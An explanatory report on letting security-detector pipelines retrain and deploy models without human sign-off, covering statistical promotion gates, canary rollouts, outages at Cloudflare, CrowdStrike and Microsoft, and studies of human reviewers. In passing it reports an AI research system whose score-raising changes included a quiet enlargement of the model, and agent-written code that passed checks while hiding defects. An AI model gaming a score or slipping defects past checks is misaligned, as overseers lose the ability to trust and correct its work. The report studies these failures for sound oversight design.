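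The replays don't show that ungated updating is safe. ToN-IoT, the dataset where harm occurred, has no timestamps, so nobody could replay it in order. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues say they cannot estimate from 13 replays how often harm occurs in practice. None of their tests combined equal training data, real drift alarms and a realistic share of attacks. They also assumed that no attacker was manipulating the training data or the probe. The support vector classifier was unusually fragile, and under drift its false positive rate on two datasets was around 30%, which they call unfit for deployment.

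The study also treats differences below half a balanced-accuracy point as immaterial. On the example network, a half-point difference due entirely to false positives could mean about 100,000 extra false alerts a day.

### When the same data choose and judge the challenger

Part of the top score among many AutoML candidates is usually luck, so a pipeline that reuses the selection data to compare the winner with the current model will overestimate the new model's performance. McNemar's test doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the two models were chosen without using that data.

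Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested model updates on five collections of prediction tasks, some of them clinical, and checked each update on separate data. When the rule was to accept any improvement in the validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the old model. That share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. Most updates to a mature detector would probably show gains of half a point or less.

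BRIDGE splits the labelled data into three parts, selects a candidate model using two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It pools the test results and resamples them 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance. The new model passes only if the 5th percentile of the gain exceeds a preset margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to between 0% and 1.7%. The paper is a single-author preprint and its tasks weren't security monitoring, but a security pipeline could easily apply the same remedy by keeping the gate's labels out of the AutoML search.

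### How many labels a comparison needs

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that tests each new version of a model automatically and works out how many labels the test needs. Its baseline is Hoeffding's bound:

n = r² × ln(1/δ) / (2 × ε²).

Here ε is the tolerated error in the estimate, δ is the accepted chance of a larger error, and r is the range of the quantity measured. In a paired comparison, an event counts as +1 if only the challenger is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise, so r is 2. Confirming a difference in accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence then takes

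n = 4 × ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 60,000 labels.

Labelling 60,000 examples at five minutes each takes 5,000 hours. If the same sample is used to test 365 daily updates, and all of the estimates must be accurate enough with 95% confidence, δ falls to 0.05/365 and n rises to about 178,000. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many users, but they assume two seconds per label, which may be enough for a picture but is too short for judging whether a suspicious login is an attack.

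A tolerance of one point is still far too coarse for the example network, because doubling the false positive rate there lowers plain accuracy by only 0.1 points. By the same formula, a tolerance of 0.01 points, or 1,000 events a day, would require 600 million labels.

Fortunately, two versions of a detector agree on nearly everything, and an event on which they agree adds nothing to the difference between them. If they disagree on at most a share p of events, Bennett's inequality gives a much smaller sample:

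n = ln(4/δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), with h(u) = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) − u.

The pipeline can estimate p, the share of events on which the two models disagree, without labels by running both on the same traffic. Analysts then need to label only the disagreements. On the example network, if each model flags about 0.1% of events, they can disagree on at most about 0.2%. For a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the test needs about 1.8 million events (n), of which analysts must label about 3,600. The labeling takes 300 hours, which is still a lot for one update but no longer unreasonable.

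Renggli and colleagues tested eight successive models that recognised emotions in text. Under Hoeffding's bound, they would have needed 44,268 labels for a tolerance of two points, but the 5,509 available were enough because successive models differed on no more than 10% of the texts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a gate on the same principle. The gate is meant either to certify that the new model's error is less than ε above the old one's or to raise an alarm that the new model is worse.

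Some comparisons will remain undecided. In ease.ml/ci, users choose beforehand whether an undecided result counts as a pass or a fail. Keeping the old model is the sensible default if it still works, but the replays show how harmful this can be once it has stopped working.

### Using the same test set again

The figure of 178,000 labels rests on the assumption that earlier results don't influence later comparisons. In a self-governing pipeline they do, because each result determines which model the next challenger must beat. Even a single pass or fail gives some information about the test set, so a pipeline that keeps adjusting to these results can end up with models that fit the test set better than they fit the network.

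After H updates there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and fails. To cover them all, Renggli and colleagues divide δ by 2ᴴ instead of H. For 365 updates at one-point tolerance, Hoeffding's bound then requires 5.1 million labels.

That is a worst case. On the example network, the gate's past decisions affect how challengers are trained, because the incumbent's alerts determine which events analysts label. If the decisions affected only the choice of incumbent, there would be at most 365 × 366 / 2 = 66,795 possible comparisons, and about 282,000 labels would be enough.

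The pipeline can avoid the larger requirement by replacing the test set every time a challenger passes. Until a challenger passes, every result has been a fail, so there is only one possible history and dividing δ by H is enough. ease.ml/ci can notify users when they need a new test set and release the old one for developing models. This works well if promotions are rare, but a pipeline that promotes a model every night would need a new test set every day.

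*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less conservative correction. Three successive updates can lead to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different tests, depending on which updates pass, and the standard correction gives each test a seventh of the permitted error rate. When a model passes, the paper's procedures transfer that test's share to later tests. The more advanced versions also take into account that successive models tend to make similar mistakes. In the paper's experiments, these procedures approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while keeping the rate of bad approvals under control.

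All of these guarantees hold only if the test data resemble the traffic the model will process. A test set that can be used for 365 daily updates is a year old by the last one, so on a changing network it may be out of date before it has been used for all 365.

### Too few attacks to measure recall

The label counts so far are for accuracy. Recall is harder to measure, because a random probe of 32 events from the example network would contain no attack 99.97% of the time. A broken challenger that never flags anything would tie with the incumbent on about 97% of these attack-free probes and beat it on the other 3%, where the incumbent raises a false alarm. A point gate, which accepts ties, would therefore promote the broken detector almost every time.

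Fernández-Barrios and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Their gate protected against harmful updates when attacks made up 5% of the traffic, but not at 1%, where most 32-event probes contained no attacks. Their main experiments avoided the problem by drawing equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections. Analysts on the example network would have to read about 1.6 million random events to find the 16 attacks for one balanced probe.

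A much larger random sample doesn't help enough. One million events would contain about ten attacks on average, but could easily contain from four to 17. With exactly ten, a detector with 90% recall catches nine on average and one with 70% recall catches seven. But the weaker detector has a 15% chance of catching nine or more, and the better one has a 26% chance of catching eight or fewer. Analysts would need roughly 40 attacks, or four million random events, to tell the two detectors apart with about a 5% risk of error either way. To compare the recall of two models to within one point by Hoeffding's bound, they would need 60,000 attacks, more than the network receives in a year and a half.

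To compare the two models' recall, analysts have to check the alerts from each. Using only attacks found in the old model's alerts would take much less work, but the old model caught all of those by definition, so the new model could only tie or lose. With both sets of alerts checked, the ratio of the two recalls is the ratio of the attacks each model caught, because the unknown total number of attacks cancels out.

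The recalls themselves remain unknown. Suppose that 100 attacks occur and both models miss 40 of them. The incumbent catches 58 and the challenger 55, with 53 in common, so analysts know of 60 attacks. They would calculate recalls of 97% and 92%, when the true figures are 58% and 55%. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes screening trials that count people as healthy if both tests miss their disease and no doctor diagnoses it during the follow-up. In the network example, the incumbent is only slightly ahead, having caught five attacks that the challenger missed and missed two that the challenger caught. Two equally good models would produce a result at least this favourable to the incumbent 23% of the time.

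Importance sampling makes better use of the analysts' time. It selects suspicious events more often than ordinary ones and corrects for this by weighting each labelled event by 1/q, where q was its chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a version that adjusts these chances as labels come in, for problems where as few as one item in a million belongs to the rare class. With a fixed number of labels, its estimates had lower average error than those of earlier methods. The benefit depends on having a rough idea of where the attacks are. If an attack looks so ordinary that its chance of selection is one in 10,000, analysts will probably never see it. If they do, it will count as 10,000 attacks and distort the estimate for that day.

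### Stored attacks and what they leave out

Most of this difficulty disappears if the security team's protected test data include a large collection of labelled attacks. With 1,000 independent examples and a recall near 90%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The pipeline can repeat the test every night without an analyst and combine the result with a false positive rate measured on recent traffic. This would at least keep the broken detector that flags nothing from replacing the old model.

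But the result covers only attacks that somebody has already caught, staged or published, and it depends on the mix of attack types. If 950 of the 1,000 examples are port scans and ten are data thefts, a model that misses every theft can still score 99%. A thousand records from one scan are also closer to one independent example than to a thousand, so the real margin of error may be much wider than the formula gives.

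*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) addresses the mix by testing each part of the data separately. Before seeing any results, the team chooses the parts, such as types of attack, and sets a tolerance for each. The pipeline keeps the incumbent unless the tests show that the upgrade stays within every tolerance. This would catch the model that misses data thefts, but it requires many more examples. With 20 types of attack, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence overall, Hoeffding's bound gives a requirement of about 4,800 examples of each type. Few teams have 4,800 independent examples of data theft, so most would have to accept a wide tolerance for the rarest attacks or ask a person to look at the individual misses.

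The team also has to keep the collection, and any other records of the same intrusions, out of the training data. If the team reserves some types of attack entirely for testing, the gate provides some evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar attacks, but the detector will never have trained on those types, even though the team already knows about them.

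## How a new model reaches production and what happens when it fails

A challenger that passes the promotion gate has done well on a sample of labelled events, but it hasn't yet run on the production servers, where events on the example network arrive at more than 100 a second. It may still crash, run too slowly or send analysts more alerts than they can review. Rollout methods limit the damage by exposing the new model to live traffic gradually and keeping the incumbent ready to take over.

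### From shadow running to full service

In shadow running, the new model scores live events but nothing acts on its scores. Cloudflare carries traffic to its customers' websites, and its *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots* describes shadow running for a model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program (a bot). Every new version starts in shadow mode, and engineers compare its scores across browsers, devices and customers. On the example network, a shadow detector could process all 10 million daily events without disturbing anyone, though every event would be scored twice. But shadow running doesn't test what happens after the score, such as whether an automatic block would break a legitimate program.

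In a canary release, perhaps 1% of machines get the new model while the rest keep the current one. A staged rollout then increases that share in steps, pausing at each step so that problems have time to appear. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains how the company releases its software this way, first to its own employees' traffic, then to customers on free plans, then more widely. Each team decides beforehand which measurements count as success or failure and how long to wait between steps. If a step fails, the system automatically starts a rollback and can page the team.

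Starting with employees and free customers limits the harm from a failure but makes the first test less representative. On the example network, the IT department's computers would be the easiest place to start. But they run many administration tools that nobody else uses, so a model could work well there and badly in the accounts department. A random selection of machines would be a better test.

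A staged rollout can expose a model's wrong predictions as well as its crashes. In *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*, Daniel Means describes an update that made Cloudflare's detector mistake some legitimate visitors for bots. As Cloudflare updated its data centres in batches, dashboards showed accuracy on home internet connections falling across the data centres in the same order. Engineers reverted the change before it reached most of them. They had to notice the pattern themselves because Cloudflare was still planning automatic alerts for drops in model performance.

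### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Part of the same bot detector later caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the request traits that the model uses to make predictions. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, which was too often for anyone to review each version. Cloudflare's software sent each new version to every machine on the network at once so that the detector could keep up with new bots.

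According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC so that its users could see some underlying tables as well as the usual ones. The query that built the feature file looked up columns by table name without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, so the file listed features more than once.

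Cloudflare's proxies, the programs that route customers' traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200. The newer version of the proxy software had no code to handle an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Errors on customer traffic began at 11:28. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025), based on outside monitoring, also places the failures at the point where bot management tried to evaluate requests.

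An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs entirely outside the company's network. The engineers suspected a huge denial-of-service attack.

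They began working to restore an earlier feature file at 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the creation and distribution of new files, then put a known good file into the distribution queue and restarted the proxies. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

Stopping automatic deployment was essential because a repaired network could otherwise have received another bad file within five minutes. A pipeline that retrains and deploys its own models also needs a way to stop automatic deployment. If it only restores the previous model, the fault that produced the bad one may produce another on the next run.

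Cloudflare already tested new versions of the model in shadow mode and released them in stages. The feature file skipped those stages because the company treated it as configuration rather than software, even though it could disable the same detector. Comparing the models' accuracy offline would have revealed the fault only if the test had loaded the file into the production proxy.

### Keeping the old version, letting traffic through or blocking it

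A system that can't use its newest detector can keep running the previous version ("fail stale"), let traffic through unchecked ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"). Suppose the detector on the example network must approve each event before it goes ahead, and a new version fails for an hour.

| Choice | Effect in one hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the previous version | Stops about 4 attacks and wrongly blocks about 417 harmless events, as usual | The old model gradually goes out of date |
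| Let everything through | Lets about 4 attacks through | An attacker who can crash the detector can get past it |
| Block everything | Stops about 4 attacks and about 417,000 harmless events | Legitimate work stops |

Keeping the previous model is clearly best if it still works. If it doesn't, blocking events is better than letting them through only if one attack does more harm than interrupting about 100,000 harmless events. If each interruption costs ten cents, an attack would have to cost more than $10,000 to justify blocking. An attack on a payment server may cost that much, but one through the staff's web browsing probably wouldn't.

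Letting traffic through is safer when people know it hasn't been checked. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam-checking systems were overloaded and checked fewer messages for almost five hours. According to Google (2026), some messages arrived with a banner warning that Gmail hadn't scanned them. A detector that only sends alerts lets everything through whenever it fails, and unless the software reports the failure separately, analysts may assume that the lack of alerts means there are no anomalies.

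A team can make this choice by accident through a default value. On 18 November, Cloudflare's older proxy software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors. Customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

### What Cloudflare changed, and what can still go wrong

In December 2025, after a second outage, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. The outage, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. Its new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and rolls the change back automatically if something goes wrong.

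The proxies also now keep the old feature file if they can't read a new one, and let traffic through if the old one is unavailable. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

The protection has exceptions. Cloudflare says its internal changes roll out gradually "in most cases" and its systems use the last good configuration "where possible". Teams also decide which kinds of configuration Snapstone should handle, so it may not cover a risk that nobody has recognised.

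The proxies could also load a file without an error even if it made the detector worse, for example if it listed 60 valid features but made the model overlook a new kind of bot. Catching that requires monitoring accuracy on labelled traffic. This matters more now that Cloudflare retrains the model itself continuously. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that the model behind the bot score no longer ships as a fixed version.

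Another outage happened while the safety work was still under way. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automatic clean-up task that engineers had written to replace a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet address ranges. Because of a bug, a query returned all the ranges instead of only those awaiting deletion. The task withdrew them gradually and had reached about 1,100, a quarter of the total, when an engineer shut it down after 50 minutes.

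Restoring the last of them took more than four hours longer, because the task had also deleted some of the ranges' settings, and reverting the code didn't bring those back. A self-governing pipeline could have the same problem if a bad model had already disabled accounts or changed firewall rules, so it needs a record of what each model did as well as a copy of the previous model.

### CrowdStrike's update was detection content

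The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 did not involve a retrained model, although people sometimes cite it as a failure of automated AI. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the faulty update contained behavioural heuristics, which are separate from the software's AI. CrowdStrike's detection engineers write these heuristics as patterns for the software to match against activity on the computer.

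The update added two patterns of a type with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

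Several checks had failed to detect the mismatch. The tests also used a wildcard in the last field, and the program that validated new content was written on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values. Several earlier updates of the same type had worked without trouble, but successful deployments prove little about an input that none of them used.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software in stages. According to the company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), each version went to CrowdStrike's own machines first, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The AI models on customers' computers came with these versions, so they had a slower and safer release process than the detection content, which didn't go through these stages.

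CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each released a small data file without the precautions they applied to software. A newly trained detector is also a data file, and a pipeline could easily skip the same precautions when deploying it. The file can crash the software that loads it just as new code can, whether or not the organisation's rules treat it as a change that needs approval.

CrowdStrike has since added a canary test for new detection content, which then goes out to successively wider groups of machines, with a waiting period after each. Customers can control when and where they receive this content. The company also fixed the underlying errors, for example by making the software check that a value exists before reading it. That check would have prevented the crash even without a staged rollout.

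### When the filter runs normally but misjudges mail

Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations, has had several failures that can be harder to notice than a crash, because its filters ran normally but misjudged legitimate mail. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that between 22 and 24 April 2025, a machine-learning model flagged messages with links to Adobe because they resembled spam. In Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft says it improved the model's logic and reprocessed the affected links.

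On 25 April, a model began marking legitimate mail from Gmail accounts as spam. By 1 May, Microsoft had returned to the previous working model, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). In a statement in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, Microsoft said it then monitored the service to confirm that the rollback had worked.

The Gmail fault therefore lasted about six days, even though a working model was available. It may have been hard to recognise from individual complaints. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a user, janakkhadka (2025), described a message that reached one recipient but was quarantined for another. A partial rollout could produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

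In its explanations, Microsoft didn't say what had changed in either model or whether a person had approved the change. It was slightly more specific about an incident in December 2024, which it blamed on a recent change to the model that filters outgoing mail. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces Microsoft's notice. These incidents are useful evidence about how long bad models can stay in service, but not about whether a human reviewer would have stopped them.

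Detection rules can fail in a similar way. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* that an updated rule for detecting suspicious links began quarantining legitimate messages on 5 February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, the problem was still not fully resolved on 11 February, partly because the process for unblocking messages was also faulty. A handful of incidents isn't enough to determine whether models or rules are riskier.

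It mattered whether administrators could override the filter. During the Gmail incident, Microsoft said that administrators may have been able to keep messages out of the junk folder by adding allow rules. In February 2026, the filter labelled messages as "high confidence" phishing, which overrode most administrator settings. Administrators could still release messages from quarantine one by one, but they couldn't stop the filter from catching more.

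A rollback also can't undo everything the bad version did. In November 2026, another update to Microsoft's anti-spam rules blocked legitimate mail to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、Outlook.com宛てメールが届かない不具合を修正 迷惑メール判定の誤りが原因* (2026) dates the first reports to about 6 November and the recovery to 9 November, after Microsoft withdrew the update. But the servers had rejected the messages instead of storing them. According to Windows Central's *Missing emails in Outlook?*, recipients couldn't find them in any folder, and the senders had to send them again.

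According to TechRadar, the Adobe incident also led users to upload more than a thousand Adobe files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies to ANY.RUN, a malware analysis service. Correcting the filter could not affect files already uploaded. ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak.

A pipeline that promotes its own models should respond to alerts with actions it can reverse, at least while a model is new. For example, it could hold a suspicious file transfer for an hour instead of deleting the file. Reversible actions don't help with attacks that the model misses, but after a rollback the pipeline can run the restored model on stored events from the period when the bad one was in service, which may reveal those attacks.

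A good version to return to can also be hard to find. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes a defect in networking software, unrelated to any model, that Microsoft deployed in July 2026. The defect spread worldwide over several weeks and caused no visible problems for more than three months. On 12 November, unusual traffic and reduced server capacity triggered it, and the normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse such an old change.

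A pipeline that deploys a new model every night would go through about 90 versions in three months. If slow poisoning or a labelling error had affected all of them, returning to yesterday's model would not fix the problem. Keeping a few much older models would help, although drift may have made them unusable.

### What a canary can detect

A canary on 1% of the example network for one hour processes about 4,200 events. The expected number of attacks among them is

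100 × 0.01 / 24 ≈ 0.042.

If attacks arrive independently and spread evenly over the network, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − e^(−0.042) ≈ 4%.

In the other 96% of cases, the canary gives no information about recall, just like a probe without attacks. The table shows the effect of a larger or longer canary.

| Canary | False alerts at the usual rate | False alerts if the rate doubles | Chance of meeting an attack |
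|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for one hour | 4 | 8 | 4% |
| 10% for one hour | 42 | 83 | 34% |
| 1% for one day | 100 | 200 | 63% |
| 10% for one day | 1,000 | 2,000 | Over 99.9% |

Running a new model on 1% of traffic for an hour is enough to reveal a crash on loading or a tenfold rise in false alerts, from about 4 to 42. A doubling is harder to detect. If the pipeline rolled back whenever it counted nine or more false alerts in that hour, it would reject about 3% of models whose false positive rate hadn't changed, but would catch a doubled rate only about 45% of the time. Over a full day, a doubling would raise the count from 100 to 200, which is easy to detect.

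A missed attack raises no alert, so it goes unnoticed even when it occurs on the part of the network running the canary. CrowdStrike lists crashes, jumps in false detections and slow performance among the failures that staged deployment can limit, but not missed attacks. If a new model's recall fell from 99% to 50%, a canary on 1% of the example network would lose about one true alert every two days, from a total of about 101 alerts a day. Even if analysts checked every alert, they would need roughly a month to detect the fall with a 5% risk of error either way, and that assumes attacks arrive at a steady, known rate.

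Real attacks also tend to cluster. If all 100 came from one compromised machine, a canary on a random 1% of machines would have a 1% chance of including that machine, however long it ran. Shadow running avoids this problem because both models process all the traffic, and analysts can check alerts that only the incumbent raises. It still can't reveal attacks that both models miss.

Cloudflare can measure the bots its model misses in production because it has another source of labels. Means explains that a separate set of heuristics identifies some bots with high confidence, so engineers can check whether the model recognises them too. These checks showed that the model was performing badly on HTTP/3, a newer web protocol missing from its training data. A signature matcher could supply similar labels on the example network, but only for known attacks, which the anomaly detector is least needed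 to catch.

The security team can also stage attacks on the canary machines. Suppose it stages 20 independent attacks and the pipeline rolls back if the detector misses two or more. A detector with 99% recall on these attacks would fail about 2% of the time, and one with 70% recall would pass less than 1% of the time. The staged attacks test the whole path from event to alert, including software that an offline test leaves out. The team has to label them as attacks in the stored data before the next training run.

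## What is gained and lost when no person approves an update

Whether a pipeline should deploy model updates without human approval depends on what an approver would add and how well people do the job in practice.

### What an approver adds

The most obvious thing a human reviewer adds is a second check for errors. Software can already do much of this, since a promotion gate can run the same tests every night and a canary can reveal a crash. But a gate only checks what its measure covers. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly changes a search-ranking model and keeps the changes that raise a single score. Using the score, the system could run without a person approving each step, but some changes that raised the score were still wrong, such as one that quietly made the model bigger. The system kept readable notes on each version, so people could review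 what it had done.

An AI reviewer could in principle replace the human one, but results so far are poor. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The study tested programming tasks rather than retrained detectors, and a reviewer with more information might do better.

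An approver may also know about changes that aren't in the data yet. If the company plans to move its file storage on Saturday, a challenger trained on Friday can pass every test and be out of date by Sunday. Software could check a calendar of planned changes if someone keeps it up to date, but people don't write everything down. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found through fieldwork in a security operations centre (the team that handles alerts) that analysts' final decisions depended on their knowledge of the organisation. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that trains and tests recommendation models by itself, but engineers still step in when business requirements change and decide on full rollout.

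Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A challenger on the example network might catch two more attacks a day but also raise 5,000 more false alerts. Software can apply a limit on how many extra false alerts to accept for each extra attack caught, but setting that limit is a decision about the company's money and staff. A person can make that decision once, in advance, as long as later trade-offs resemble the ones that person had in mind.

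Finally, sign-off makes a named person responsible for the decision. *AURA* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation software and proposes fixes, requires a named person to take responsibility for every change that is released. Software can't be held responsible for the result, even if it can record a name. An organisation could instead make one person responsible for the whole pipeline. That person would be responsible for hundreds of models they had never looked at, which seems fair only if they can change the pipeline's rules and stop it.

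### What the organisation gains without sign-off

Automation lets a small team maintain far more detectors. *Anomaly Detection for Incident Response at Scale* (Wang, Tangirala and colleagues, 2024) describes AIDR, which monitors business and system health at Walmart. During three months of validation, it ran more than 3,000 models and scored new data every minute. It gave early warning of 37 major incidents, 63% of the total, and cut the average time to detect one by more than seven minutes. The pricing, payments and network teams' models detected all ten of their incidents, but the operations team's models detected only 27 of 48. Most of the monitoring concerned system health rather than security, though the network models also helped stop four denial-of-service attacks from becoming incidents.

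AIDR checks its models for drift daily. When it finds a model that has drifted, the team that uses the model still gets a message, with a graph of the model's behaviour before and after retraining. Full retraining starts when the team approves or when a time limit runs out. Wang and colleagues don't report how often teams refused or didn't answer. They evaluated their own system and didn't compare it with one that waits for approval, so the detection results don't show what the automation contributed.

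In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, on a measure of sales traffic, one model had a balanced accuracy of 86% and a precision of 10%. Another had a balanced accuracy of 85% and a precision of 97%. A gate that used balanced accuracy alone would pick the first, but a reviewer might notice that 90% of its alerts are false. Wang and colleagues say most of their users wouldn't want that model.

Approval at this scale takes a lot of time. If every one of 3,000 models retrained weekly and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take

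3,000 × 10 / 60 = 500 hours a week,

or the full working time of 12 or 13 people. If only the 5% of models that had drifted retrained each week, the load would fall to 25 hours. Ten minutes is also short. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer could check two of the challenger's alerts, so most of the review would consist of reading the gate's own summary.

A good replacement also reaches the network sooner when no one has to approve it. After the file storage move, the old detector produces 20,000 extra false alerts a day. If a challenger that fixes this is ready on Friday evening but waits 60 hours for approval, the delay adds 50,000 false alerts.

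Automatic tests are also more consistent. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement*, most organisations decide whether to promote a model without a formal statistical test. An automatic gate applies the same test to the last model of the week as to the first, but a mistake in the test affects all 3,000 models.

### Whether reviewers catch bad updates

There seems to be no experiment in which people approve or reject retrained security models. The closest is a Microsoft trial of an AI agent that judges whether reported e-mails are malicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts 25 e-mails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group worked without the agent. Each set of e-mails included one malicious e-mail that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless e-mail that it had supposedly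 flagged.

| Agent's mistake | Analysts who got it wrong after seeing the verdict | Analysts who got it wrong without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared a malicious e-mail | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged a harmless e-mail | 54% | 48% |

Because the six-point difference in the second row could be chance, Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's alarms uncritically. However, the agent's reassurance nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed. A challenger that has passed its gate comes with similar reassurance.

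Microsoft, which sells the agent, interprets these results as support for not showing analysts the e-mails that the agent clears. The results could equally support asking analysts for their own verdict before showing them the agent's. Reviewers of new models could likewise examine the disputed events before they see whether the new model passed.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with an AI agent, which sometimes produced code that passed automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where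 they missed it. Each task involved a single function, so ten minutes seems too short to review a whole detector.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A recent failure may also have helped. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and seeing a visible failure made no difference overall. If the effect is real, reviewers could miss bad updates because most of the updates they see would be good.

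If 1% of the 3,000 weekly updates were bad and reviewers caught them at the rate at which these participants caught defects, they would stop 12 of the 30 bad updates. This would take about 42 hours of review for each one stopped.

Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work. Rejecting a model also takes more work than approving it with one click, because someone usually has to investigate.

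This tendency to rely too much on automated output is called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found it under the same conditions reported a much weaker effect. There is therefore fair reason to expect security engineers to be less prone to this bias than volunteers. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing realistic work, and the agent's reassurance still misled many of them.

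Approval requests would also compete for the attention of analysts already tired by alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that screening algorithms have advanced faster than tests of them in real operations, so it's hard to say how much of this burden software can remove.

### Who wants a person to decide

Several governments want people to make the final decision when an algorithm has serious consequences. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Their best argument is that a person can respond to cases the algorithm's designers didn't foresee when they wrote its rules, and can answer for the outcome.

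Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found little evidence to support them. People tend to follow wrong advice from algorithms and override correct advice, and training doesn't reliably fix this. Green argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Governments therefore have a reason to require oversight even if it doesn't work.

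The Commission's own later research supports this. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair.

Green's evidence concerns individual decisions, such as whether a judge should follow a risk score. Someone who approves a detector may do better, because that one decision affects 10 million events a day and the approver can ask for more tests first. Green's point about blame still applies, since an engineer who has ten minutes and a summary takes responsibility for faults that he or she had little chance of finding. Green proposes that the institution justify the system in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using the system. For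 a company's pipeline, the nearest equivalent is to approve the retraining and deployment procedure based on such evidence, instead of approving each model.

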